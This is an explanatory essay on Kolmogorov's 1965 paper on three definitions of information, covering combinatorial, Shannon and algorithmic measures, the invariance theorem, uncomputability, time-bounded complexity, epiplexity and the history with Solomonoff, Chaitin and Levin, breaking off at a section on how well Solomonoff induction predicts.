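# Kolmogorov's 1965 paper "Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information"

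## Why did Kolmogorov want a new measure of information?

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published a nine-page paper that set three definitions of "quantity of information" side by side. The Russian original, *Три подхода к определению понятия «количество информации»* (1965), reached a new journal, *Problemy Peredachi Informatsii* (Problems of Information Transmission), on 9 January of that year. It opened the first issue, as the journal's editors recalled with some pride in *Андрей Николаевич Колмогоров*, a note for the centenary of his birth. English readers mostly know the paper from a translation, *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968). One definition counts possibilities and another weighs them by probability. The remaining one, which now bears Kolmogorov's name, takes the length of the shortest program that produces an object. (The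 American researcher Ray Solomonoff had reached it earlier, while working on prediction.)

Kolmogorov, who had given probability theory its modern axioms in 1933, had a narrow complaint about using it to measure information. He wanted to know how much information a single object holds, or holds about another single object, but probabilities describe collections. DeDeo's introduction to the paper, *Inspiring, Enigmatic, Incomplete*, presents the probabilistic approach as what Kolmogorov meant to transcend. Kolmogorov gives that approach more credit than this suggests, acknowledging its successes and asking where they end.

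### Counting possibilities

The unit in all three approaches is the bit, the amount of information that settles a choice between two alternatives. Two bits settle a choice among four, ten bits a choice among 1,024, and in general it takes log₂ N bits to pick out one of N. Kolmogorov's combinatorial entropy is simply this number. If a variable x can take N values, then

H(x) = log₂ N,

and naming the value removes that much entropy. When variables range independently, their numbers of possibilities multiply, so their entropies add. The idea was not new. Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory, had started from the same count, as Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, acknowledged by crediting the logarithm to his predecessor Hartley.

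Kolmogorov's first example is a word made of k binary digits and a single "2". The digits can take 2^k patterns and the "2" can stand in any of k + 1 places, which makes 2^k(k + 1) words. For k = 7 there are 128 × 8 = 1,024 words, so identifying one takes exactly 10 bits, seven for the digits and three for the position of the "2".

Textbooks covered this approach only briefly, and Kolmogorov thought it essential to stress that it needs no assumption about probability. Counting alone produces the formula that people usually associate with probability. In *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective*, Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008) count exactly the texts of n letters in which each letter makes up a fixed share pᵢ of the text. They show that the base-2 logarithm of this number is n times the sum of pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), give or take a term of order log n. The pᵢ are proportions in a finished text, so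 nothing is drawn at random. For strings of 1,000 binary digits with exactly 100 ones, the direct count gives 464 bits and the formula gives 469.

A coding method need not start from the proportions for the whole message. Kolmogorov observes that applying the formula to separate segments of a message never gives a larger total than applying it to the whole. For example, the formula gives 1,000 bits for five hundred zeros followed by five hundred ones. If the message is split in the middle, the formula gives zero bits for each half, and the only bits needed are those that record where the cut is and which digit each half contains.

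He then turned to language. M. Ratner and N. Svetlova had estimated the combinatorial entropy of Russian texts built from the words in Ozhegov's dictionary and constrained only by grammar. Their estimate was 1.9 ± 0.1 bits per character, counting spaces, which allows about 2^190 grammatical texts of 100 characters, nearly all of them surely nonsense. Experiments at Moscow University, in which people guessed how literary passages would continue, gave a lower figure for literary texts of no more than 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character. Manin (2006), in *Experiments on predictability of word in context*, gives Shannon's comparable range for English as 0.6 to 1.3. Kolmogorov found the gap between grammatical and literary texts quite natural, since literature has to satisfy more than grammar.

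Kolmogorov seems to have especially enjoyed calculating how much verse form restricts a writer's choices. He estimated that the conventions of a genre probably reduce the freedom of choice from 1.9 bits per character to 1.1 or 1.2 at most. Classical rhymed iambic tetrameter, the metre of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, uses up about 0.4 of those remaining bits, given some natural limits on how often a sentence runs over the end of a line. (The English translation mistakenly has "frequency of syllables" here.) That comes to 10 bits for a line of 25 characters, so roughly one stylistically acceptable line in a thousand would also fit the form. The poet has 0.7 or 0.8 bits per character left for everything else. Translating verse is harder because the original has already fixed the content, so a verse translation is possible only if the remaining freedom of wording is at least 0.4 bits per character.

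Kolmogorov doesn't show how he arrived at the figure of 0.4, but a manuscript that probably dates from 1962 shows the kind of calculation he had in mind. Kolmogorov and Rychkova's *Russian Poetry Rhythm Analysis and Probability Theory* multiplies together the frequencies in prose of words with given stress patterns to predict how often each rhythm would occur if a poet chose words freely within the metre. For one type of line in *Eugene Onegin*, it predicts that four possible placements of word boundaries will occur in 6, 45, 43 and 6 per cent of cases, which fits Pushkin's actual shares of 9, 48, 42 and 1 per cent well. This method relies on frequencies throughout, so the verse estimate may depend more on statistics than its place in the combinatorial part of the 1965 paper suggests.

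Manin found that missing words were about as hard to guess in Russian poetry as in prose, based on almost 900,000 guesses by more than 8,000 players of an online game. Metre and rhyme make a poem's words easier to guess, but its less predictable meaning offsets this.

Counting also yields a measure of the information in one variable about another. Suppose that only some pairs of values (x, y) can occur. Once x is known, fewer values of y may remain, and the logarithm of the number that remain is the conditional entropy H(y|x). The information that x gives about y is the drop:

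I(x : y) = H(y) − H(y|x).

Kolmogorov's own example has three values of x and four of y, with a plus sign for each possible pair.

| | y = 1 | y = 2 | y = 3 | y = 4 | I(x : y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | + | + | + | + | 0 bits |
| x = 2 | + | − | + | − | 1 bit |
| x = 3 | − | + | − | − | 2 bits |

Before x is known, y has four possible values and therefore 2 bits of entropy. If x is 1, all four remain possible and the entropy is unchanged. If x is 3, only one remains and the entropy falls to zero. This reduction in entropy is the information x gives about y. It can never be negative, because learning x can only rule out values of y. But it can be asymmetric. Learning that x = 1 gives no information about y, while learning that y = 4 determines x, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information about x.

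Kolmogorov conceded that this approach had received little attention, which he attributed to the considerably richer set of concepts that probabilities bring. *Information width* (Ratsaby, 2018) later extended it to measure the value of side information in learning problems, such as the knowledge that an unknown function belongs to a class with a certain property.

### Adding probabilities

In Shannon's theory an outcome of probability p counts for log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes count for more. Shannon entropy is the average of this quantity over all outcomes:

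H = Σ p log₂(1/p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An event with probability 0.1 has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because we can usually predict that it won't happen. The formula gives log₂ N, the combinatorial entropy, when all N outcomes are equally likely, and less otherwise.

Probabilities help mainly by making it possible to average over x. If the seven possible pairs in the earlier table are equally likely, the information x gives about y, averaged over x, is 0.52 bits, and so is the information y gives about x, averaged over y. The two averages are equal for any choice of probabilities. Kolmogorov describes this symmetric quantity as a measure of how closely x and y are connected. It is often finite even for continuous variables, whose entropy is infinite.

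The information in an individual observation can be negative, which Kolmogorov called a paradox. Suppose that it rains on one day in ten, that the barometer drops sharply on one day in ten, and that the chance of rain after a drop is one half. The uncertainty about rain is 0.47 bits before anyone looks at the barometer and 1 bit after a drop. The information in the drop is therefore 0.47 − 1, or about −0.53 bits, although anyone who saw it has plainly learned something useful.

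On the other nine days in ten, the chance of rain falls below 6 per cent, a gain of 0.16 bits. Averaged over all days, the barometer gives about +0.09 bits. Shannon had proved that this average can never be negative. Kolmogorov concluded that, in the probabilistic theory, only the average is a true measure of information.

The minus sign appears because the definition equates information with a fall in uncertainty. The paradox is not a contradiction, and it can be avoided by measuring how far the reading shifts the probabilities. This measure, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages log₂ of the ratio of new to old probability, using the new probabilities as weights. It gives +0.74 bits for the drop, and the average over all days is still 0.09 bits. Both measures are reasonable and give the same average, but they can differ for a single reading, which is the case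 Kolmogorov cared about.

### Telegrams, a novel and a cuckoo

Kolmogorov accepted the use of probability for messages that come in large numbers, are only weakly connected and follow stable statistical laws. His example was congratulatory telegrams. A telegraph service can count how often each phrase occurs, treat the frequencies as probabilities and work out the channel capacity it needs to deliver everything on time. Shannon had used nearly the same example in 1948, when telegraph companies were already sending standard greetings as short sequences of numbers.

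This definition is harder to apply to Tolstoy's *War and Peace*. One could place the novel in a collection of "possible novels" and assume some probability for each, or treat its scenes as a random sequence in which the links between scenes fade out over a few pages. Kolmogorov posed both suggestions as questions and evidently expected the answer to be no.

Kolmogorov was just as doubtful about the "quantity of hereditary information" needed to reproduce a cuckoo ("roach" in the English translation). Nobody could say where a probability distribution over possible species would come from. Counting the species that have ever lived gives under 100 bits, which he dismissed as unacceptably small. That is enough to pick the cuckoo out of a list, but it doesn't help to make one. One could instead treat the bird's traits as loosely connected random variables. The way mutation works lends this some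 support, but natural selection produces traits that fit together, so the assumption fails.

The remark about fading links can now be tested. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) used four language models, which assign probabilities to the next piece of a text, to measure how many bits are needed to encode each further character as the model receives more of the preceding text. In web text, the number was still falling at about 10,000 characters, or several pages, with no sign of a plateau. Poems needed more bits per character, and their number seemed to level off. The texts were not Tolstoy's, but the results suggest that links don't fade quickly in much ordinary prose and that Kolmogorov's doubt was well placed.

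Language models weaken Kolmogorov's other objection. Each one is an explicit probability distribution over texts, much like the one he thought it unreasonable to postulate, and the resulting entropy estimates are sensible. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a rate for English equivalent to roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, in line with Shannon's old estimate of about 1. But measuring the information in a single book remains difficult. As *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) points out, nobody knows the true probability distribution of a language, so every such estimate depends on a model. A model trained on *War and Peace* could give the novel a far shorter code than one that wasn't.

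A defender of Shannon would reply that he set out to solve an engineering problem, not to measure novels. The problem was to reproduce at one point a message selected at another, and Shannon declared the meaning of messages irrelevant to it. The equipment has to work for every message in a set, because the designer cannot know in advance which one will be sent. A measure for one message alone would be useless to that designer, since a single bit can transmit all of *War and Peace* if sender and receiver agree beforehand that "1" stands for the book. On this view, the question is well posed only when the set of alternatives is specified. Shannon could then prove that if a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol and a channel has a capacity of C bits per second, no code can average more than C/H symbols per second, and suitable codes come as close to that rate as one likes.

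This defence seems correct but incomplete. Kolmogorov's examples show a limit of Shannon's theory, not an error in it. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Peter Grünwald and Paul Vitányi call both notions natural, with Shannon's describing the random source rather than the object and Kolmogorov's describing the object itself, however it arose.

The one-bit codebook is a problem for Kolmogorov too, because if anyone may write a private codebook, the code for a single object can be any length. He solved this by replacing codebooks with computer programs. A program here is a finite string of zeros and ones that a machine follows to turn an input into an output. The rule it carries out is called a partial computable function, "partial" because the program may run forever on some inputs. For example, a program might search for a whole number whose square equals the input by trying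 each whole number in turn. It stops when the input is 9 but runs forever when the input is 10. A codebook, which turns code words into messages, is a very simple partial computable function.

A universal machine can imitate any other machine when given a description of it, much as an ordinary computer can run any programming language that has an interpreter. On such a machine, the private codebook counts toward the length of the program, because its contents have to be included there. A program that prints *War and Peace* must contain the text of the novel in some compressed form, unless the machine already contains it.

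## How does the algorithmic definition work, and what does it leave out?

Kolmogorov's remaining definition measures the information in an object by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Kolmogorov starts with the case in which the program has something to work from. A programming method is a partial computable function φ that takes a program p and an object x and returns an object y. The conditional complexity of y given x is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y:

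K_φ(y|x) = min { length of p : φ(p, x) = y }.

If no program does this, the complexity is infinite. The complexity of y alone, K(y), is the special case in which x is a fixed object of no use to the program (Kolmogorov picks the number 1). The information in x about y is the saving that x makes possible:

I(x : y) = K(y) − K(y|x).

The formula has the same form as in the other two approaches, with program length in place of entropy. Suppose y records a million coin tosses and x is the same record backwards. A program that produces y without x has to contain practically the whole record, but a program given x needs only a few instructions for reversing a string, so x holds nearly all the information in y.

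Kolmogorov thought this relation between two objects was the most fruitful notion of information. Real objects are very complex, perhaps infinitely so, but a fairly schematic description of two separate objects covers everything that connects them. We can learn a good deal about a region from a map, even though the microscopic structure of the map's paper and ink has nothing to do with that of the ground.

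### The invariance theorem

A string's complexity depends on φ. Shen (2014) points out in *Algorithmic information theory* that for any string we can design a machine that prints it whenever the program is the single digit 0. The string then has a complexity of 1 on that machine, as with the one-bit codebook for *War and Peace*. No single machine can match all of these machines exactly, because there aren't enough short programs for all the strings.

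Kolmogorov's "fundamental theorem", now usually called the invariance theorem, shows that one machine can come within a constant of every other. There is a partial computable function A such that, for every partial computable function φ,

K_A(y|x) ≤ K_φ(y|x) + C_φ,

where C_φ depends on φ but not on x or y. The proof takes four steps.

1. Logicians already knew that a universal function Φ exists. If we number the partial computable functions suitably, Φ(n, u) gives whatever function number n gives for the input u.
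2. Let the programs for A be pairs (n, q), where n is the number of a machine and q is a program for that machine. Define A((n, q), x) = Φ(n, (q, x)).
3. Take any φ, let n be its number, and let p be the shortest program for which φ(p, x) = y. The pair (n, p) then makes A produce y as well.
4. The pair is longer than p by a fixed amount. A has to be able to tell where n ends, so we can write each digit of n twice and then add 01 as a marker. If n is 101, the pair is 11001101 followed by p, which is 8 bits longer than p however long p is.

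The constant is therefore the price of specifying φ. For the one-bit codebook, that includes the text of the novel.

Kolmogorov called methods with this property asymptotically optimal. Any two of them can simulate each other, so their complexities differ by at most a constant, which corresponds to the length of a compiler. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses LISP and Java as an example. The length of a LISP program that translates Java limits how much shorter the shortest Java program can be than the shortest LISP program with the same output, and a translator in the other direction sets the opposite limit.

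The definition also avoids the paradox of negative information, apart from a constant. A program can always ignore x, so having x never makes y much harder to produce. I(x : y) therefore never falls below some fixed negative number.

### How large is the constant?

The theorem sets no upper limit on the constant. Kolmogorov noted that fixing a single machine would remove the uncertainty, but he doubted that anyone could choose one without being arbitrary. He expected the choice to matter little. In the Russian original, he expects estimates from different "reasonable" methods to diverge by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. The English translation states that they "will converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", which makes little sense.

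This is a conjecture about reasonable methods, and it would fail for a machine built around one particular novel. If it holds, the complexity of *War and Peace* is nearly the same under any reasonable method. At about 1 bit per character, a novel of three million characters has a complexity of roughly three million bits, so a difference of a few hundred bits is negligible.

For short strings, the constant is large compared with the complexity itself. Kolmogorov thought it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 holds about 1100. Shen likewise says it is meaningless to ask whether 000100010001001 is more complex than 10010000000, because the answer depends on the machine.

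Large objects give sensible figures. Kolmogorov imagined taking an ordinary table of random digits and replacing each digit by the last digit of its square:

| Old digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New digit | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

Specifying a random decimal digit takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits. A new digit of 0 or 5 identifies the old digit. Any other new digit could have come from two old ones (a 1 from either 1 or 9), which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. This happens for eight of the ten old digits, so the average uncertainty is 0.8 bits. Each new digit therefore carries log₂ 10 − 0.8, or about 2.52, bits of information about the old one. For a table of 10,000 digits, that is about 25,200 bits.

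Kolmogorov also reinterpreted the results of the Moscow guessing experiments as upper estimates of conditional complexity, where the given x is what the guesser already knows about the language, style and content. N. G. Rychkova's estimates were 0.9 to 1.1 bits per character, so low that less successful guessers said Rychkova had a telepathic link with the authors. Kolmogorov believed his definition was also the right one, in principle, for the cuckoo's hereditary information, however hard that might be to estimate.

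### Incompressible strings and randomness

Very few strings have a description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 programs shorter than k bits. To shorten a string by more than 10 bits, we need a program shorter than n − 10 bits, and there are fewer than 2^(n−10) of those. Each program prints at most one string, so on any machine fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of n digits can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

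Kolmogorov thought the algorithmic definition might provide a new basis for probability theory. Every sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses has the same probability, 2^−1000, yet a thousand tails in a row would make anyone suspicious. Shen explains that this sequence stands out because it has low complexity. The first thousand binary digits of π would also look like cheating, even to someone who hadn't thought of that sequence before the tosses.

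Kolmogorov's definition applies to any large finite set that has a short description. If the set has N members, a program can specify one of them by describing the set and giving the member's position in it, which takes about log₂ N bits. By the counting argument, almost all members need about that many bits, and Kolmogorov calls these the random members of the set. For example, about 2^464 strings of 1,000 binary digits have exactly 100 ones. A typical one has a complexity of about 464 bits, so it is random as a member of that set, though far from random among all strings of 1,000 digits.

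Kolmogorov stressed in *Logical Basis for Information Theory and Probability Theory* (1968) that there is no sharp line between random and regular finite strings. The Swedish mathematician Per Martin-Löf, who had worked with him in Moscow, drew such a line for infinite sequences.

### Why nobody can compute K

K(x) can't be found by running every short program to see which ones print x, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them. The Russian text of the 1965 paper therefore says that K "need not be" computable, which the English translation strengthens to "cannot".

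The stronger statement is true. Shen traces the proof to Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that twelve words cannot describe. Suppose that some program could compute K. We could then write another program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity above a million bits. This new program would need only the K-calculator, the number one million and a few instructions. If that came to, say, 10,000 bits, a program of 10,000 bits would have printed a string that no program of up to a million bits can print. (If the calculator were longer than a million bits, a larger number would give the same contradiction.)

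We can still find upper bounds on K(x) by running all programs side by side and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This bound eventually reaches K(x), but in general we can't tell when it has. The size of a compressed copy of x, plus the length of the program that unpacks it, also gives an upper bound.

Lower bounds on complexity are much harder to prove. The American mathematician Gregory Chaitin used the same argument to prove a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any sound formal system of mathematics, there is some number M such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than M, even though all but finitely many strings do.

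### How the three measures fit together

Although the three measures apply to different things, they agree closely in many cases. For a random source whose probabilities a program can compute, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that the average K of the outcomes is at least the Shannon entropy H, and at most H plus the length of the shortest program for the probabilities, plus a constant. (The proof uses prefix complexity, a variant in which no valid program is the beginning of another.)

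For a fair coin, the program for the probabilities is short, so the average K of n tosses is close to n bits. A source that always sends *War and Peace* has zero entropy, but its only message has high complexity. The theorem still holds, because a program for this source's probabilities has to contain the novel.

Mathematicians can often prove a result about one measure of information by translating it into another. In *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension*, Posobin and Shen (2018) took a string of n bits with complexity 0.5n and flipped each bit with probability 1 per cent. For all large enough n, this raises the complexity to at least 0.501n with probability at least 99 per cent. To prove the general result, they turned a known theorem about Shannon entropy into a statement about the sizes of sets. That statement carries over to K because fewer than 2^k strings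 have complexity below k, and each member of a small, easily described set has a short description.

The three measures differ on symmetry, that is, on whether x contains as much information about y as y does about x. Averaged Shannon information is symmetric, and combinatorial information need not be. Algorithmic information, defined using K, is nearly symmetric. For strings of n bits, the two amounts differ by at most a constant times log n. Kolmogorov wrote in 1968 that he and Martin-Löf had been held up because they could not derive the familiar formulas, including the symmetry of information, from the new definition. The formulas turned out to hold only up to a logarithmic term, which he called "unexpected".

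The proof compares K(x) + K(y|x) with K(x, y), the complexity of the pair. A program for x and a program that turns x into y can be combined to produce the pair, with extra bits to mark where the first program ends. K(x, y) therefore exceeds the sum by at most a logarithmic number of bits.

For the reverse, let m be the complexity of the pair, and suppose that about 2^a different objects y form a pair of complexity at most m with this x. Given x, we can then identify y by its position in a list of these objects, which takes about a bits. There are only about 2^m pairs of such low complexity in total, so at most about 2^(m−a) objects x can have that many partners, and we can identify ours with about m − a bits. The two descriptions add up to about m bits, plus logarithmic terms for writing down m and a. It follows that

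I(x : y) ≈ K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

which stays the same if x and y change places. Kolmogorov's tables of digits illustrate this. The old table determines the new one completely, and the new table has a complexity of only 2.52 bits per digit, so the information is 2.52 bits per digit in this direction too.

### Computing time

Kolmogorov ended the 1965 paper by conceding an important flaw in his definition. K ignores how hard it is to compute the object from the program, and some objects have very short programs that produce them only through computations too long to carry out. He proposed studying how the necessary program length depends on the difficulty allowed. If we measure difficulty by the number of steps, this gives the time-bounded complexity K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. As t grows, K^t(x) falls until it reaches K(x).

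The gap between a string's complexity with and without a time limit can be very large. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) gives a proof that starts from any computable time limit t(n), such as 2ⁿ steps. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, so at least one string is not the output of any of these programs within t(n) steps. Let x be the first such string in dictionary order. Since no program shorter than n bits outputs x within the time limit, K^t(x) is at least n.

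But x also has a very short program, which runs every program shorter than n bits for t(n) steps and prints the first n-bit string that none of them printed. The time limit guarantees that this search ends, although it takes far more than t(n) steps. Only the number n differs from one such program to the next, and writing it takes about log₂ n bits, so K(x) is at most about log₂ n plus a constant. For a string of a million bits, that is about 20 bits plus the constant, while any program that prints x within t(n) steps is at least a million bits long.

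Kolmogorov never published the further study he had promised. Semenov and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that running times depend on the type of machine, and no type is obviously the right one. The second is that questions about K^t soon lead to P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

### Separating structure from noise

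K also does not distinguish structure from noise. A record of a million coin tosses is about as complex as a string of its length can be, but there is nothing to learn from it. In a 1974 talk, Kolmogorov considered two-part descriptions, in which the first part describes a set that contains the string and the second gives the string's position in that set. For a typical string of 1,000 binary digits with 100 ones, the description of the set captures the regularity, and the 464 bits that give the position are noise.

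This split still assumes unlimited computing time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, introduced a version for an observer who can compute for only T steps. They consider programs P that assign probabilities to possible data X and can, within T steps, both calculate the probability of a given item and generate samples. Among these, they choose the program that minimises

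length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

This total is the length of the program in bits plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data using it. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that this observer can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that looks like noise to the observer.

Epiplexity is a property of a random source, whereas Kolmogorov aimed to measure individual objects. Finzi and colleagues show that the most direct version for single strings fails. With a time limit, a general-purpose interpreter with a built-in timer can serve as the "structure" of every string, which leaves everything specific to the string in the other part of the description.

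K^t would not solve the problem either. A secure pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long output that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The output has a low K^t because the generator and the seed reproduce it quickly, but it looks like noise to anyone without the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that an n-bit output has nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length.

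They also tried the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all change at once according to a fixed rule. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits can specify any of them. They started with random rows of 64 cells, ran them for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using datasets of 100 million tokens (the units these models process).

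With rule 15, the models soon predicted the result perfectly, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so the data had maximal time-bounded entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 gave high epiplexity because the models kept improving slowly with more computation. Three rules of the same length produced very different amounts of learnable structure.

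A comparison of real data, limited to 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, found the most epiplexity in web text, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images counted as random.

High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on a new task, since the structure it learned may be irrelevant there. The estimates also come from one family of neural networks, while the definition covers all programs that meet the time limit. The estimation method that needs less compute relies on a heuristic argument and typically gives values several times higher than the more rigorous method, although the two often rank datasets similarly. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. This is a weak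 guarantee, and their estimates for some natural data grow much faster.

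## Who else found the idea, and how did it lead to Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

Ray Solomonoff had the idea first, in 1960, while looking for a general method of prediction. Kolmogorov reached it independently a few years later and was the first to publish it in a precise form. Gregory Chaitin, then a student in New York, arrived at much the same definition in 1965.

### Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin

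Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he attended courses by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to base probability on logic. Shannon's work led Solomonoff to what he called the "Information Packing Problem", which was how to store a body of data in as few bits as possible. Grace Solomonoff (2026) quotes his recollection of this problem in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*. In Shannon's theory, probable messages get short codes, so he hoped to work backwards from short codes to probabilities. He then ran into the difficulty that any body of data can be stored in a single bit if the codebook is defined to suit it.

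Solomonoff spent the summer of 1956 at the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought every mathematical problem amounted to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a given output. Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence continues was not such a problem. McCarthy replied that if a machine had produced the sequence so far, whatever it printed next would surely be a reasonable guess. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, the discussion got no further.

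Solomonoff's 1960 report extended the idea with a universal machine. He proposed that a sequence whose shortest description has n binary digits should have a prior probability of 2^−n. The report went to every Air Force contractor with any interest in the subject. Two journal articles followed in 1964, and they outline an argument for the invariance theorem.

Kolmogorov was meanwhile working on tables of random numbers. In *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen trace his progress through the titles of his Moscow talks. One title, from April 1963, includes the phrase "a complexity measure for finite binary strings". He certainly had the definition by the autumn of 1964, when a colleague explained it to Martin-Löf. The 1965 paper does not cite Solomonoff. In 1968 Kolmogorov wrote that, as far as he knew, Solomonoff had published the idea first,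 and that he himself had reached similar conclusions in 1963–64, before hearing of Solomonoff's work. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen accept that Kolmogorov found the idea independently, as do Gács and Vitányi.

Chaitin recalls suggesting, in an essay he wrote on entering high school in 1962, that a string is random if no program shorter than the string produces it. He worked the idea out in the summer of 1965, and a journal received the first half of the result that October. In *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences* (1966), he measured the size of a program by the number of states of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

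Chaitin asked the reader to imagine a scientist watching a system that either emits a ray of light or doesn't, once a second. The scientist writes down a 1 or a 0 each time and looks for a law. A list of the whole record does not count as a theory, and the shorter the program that computes the record, the more pattern there is. Chaitin added that general relativity counts as simple in this sense even though its predictions take very long calculations. Kolmogorov thought it a flaw that the definition doesn't account for computing time. Chaitin learned of Kolmogorov's paper only afterwards and acknowledged in a footnote that it had essentially the same definition. The second half of Chaitin's work, which defines complexity as generally as Kolmogorov had, did not appear until 1969.

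The name "Kolmogorov complexity" therefore doesn't reflect the order of discovery. Solomonoff's publications seem to have attracted little attention until Kolmogorov began citing them in 1968, and they were hard to use. In the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff warns that the paper contains few rigorous results, and in the article he invites readers to modify one of his equations if it proves "meaningless, inconsistent" or unreasonable. Kolmogorov told his student Leonid Levin to read and cite this work, but Levin soon gave up in frustration. Solomonoff also treated complexity only as an auxiliary quantity, whereas Kolmogorov defined it precisely, proved a theorem about it and had a circle of gifted students to develop it. In *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory*, Vitanyi considers the name "Solomonoff complexity"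 but finds "Kolmogorov complexity" too well entrenched.

Martin-Löf extended the theory to infinite sequences. He called such a sequence random if it passes every statistical test that an algorithm can carry out. Each test rejects a set of sequences that its algorithm can cover with intervals of arbitrarily small total probability.

### From program length to probability

Solomonoff needed a probability because he wanted to use Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. It doesn't supply the prior probabilities.

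A thousand coin flips that all land tails look suspicious because a short program can print that sequence. Solomonoff's theory turns this suspicion into a prior probability by using coin flips to choose the bits of a program instead of the bits of the data, as Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi explain in *Algorithmic probability* (2007). A particular program of l bits then has probability 2^−l, so a string with a short program is far more likely than one without.

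If every binary string can be a program, these weights cannot be probabilities, because their sum is infinite. There are 2^l programs of length l, each with weight 2^−l, so the programs of each length have a total weight of 1, and there is no limit to the length. In 1960 Solomonoff multiplied the weight of each program of length l by (1 − ε)^l, where ε is a small positive number. This makes the sum finite, but ε is arbitrary and can badly distort the comparison. With ε = 0.01, the weight of a 1,000-bit program is divided by about 23,000.

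A better solution is to allow only programs that show where they end. In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), Chaitin compared a computer to the receiver on a communication channel. The receiver has to separate successive code words without markers between them, which it can do if no code word is the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have this property, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to 1.

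The total can't exceed 1 for such a set, because the weights are the probabilities of mutually exclusive events. Each program's weight is the probability that an endless series of coin tosses begins with that program. The tosses can't begin with two different programs from the set, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other.

The length of the shortest program of this kind is the prefix complexity of a string. It exceeds ordinary complexity by at most a logarithmic term, because the program must also mark its own end. Levin had defined an equivalent quantity in his 1971 thesis. The examiners in Novosibirsk rejected the thesis despite favourable reviews, and mentioned his "unclear political position". He and Péter Gács published the idea in 1974, and Chaitin found it independently. Prefix complexity also gave a simple description of Martin-Löf's random sequences. They are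 the infinite sequences whose first n digits have prefix complexity of at least n minus a constant, for every n. Martin-Löf had tried something similar with ordinary complexity, but no sequence satisfies that condition, because the complexity of its first n digits always falls too low for some n.

### The universal prior

With prefix programs, the universal prior of a string x is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p that print x.

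A string whose shortest program has 100 bits gets a probability of about 2^−100, and one whose shortest program has 110 bits gets about 2^−110, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. Longer programs for the same string also count, but Levin proved that log₂(1/m(x)), where m(x) is the probability of x, equals the prefix complexity of x up to a constant. All the longer programs together can therefore raise the probability only by a bounded factor.

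Prediction requires a version for sequences that are still growing. Imagine a machine that reads its program one digit at a time and prints its output one digit at a time, never erasing anything. Let M(x) be the probability that the output starts with x when coin tosses supply the program. After observing x, Solomonoff induction gives the continuation y the probability

M(xy) / M(x).

Suppose that only two programs fit the data so far, one of 100 bits and one of 110, and that they predict different next digits. The formula gives the shorter program's digit a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9 per cent. Every program that fits the data has nonzero weight, however long it is, so if the other digit appears, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one makes all further predictions.

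M is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing another digit, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x). In a 1970 paper with Alexander Zvonkin, Levin allowed for this by working with "semimeasures", for which the sum can be smaller. Solomonoff disliked this and preferred to rescale M. The drawback of rescaling is that a program can approximate M from below, but not the rescaled version.

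### How well does it predict?

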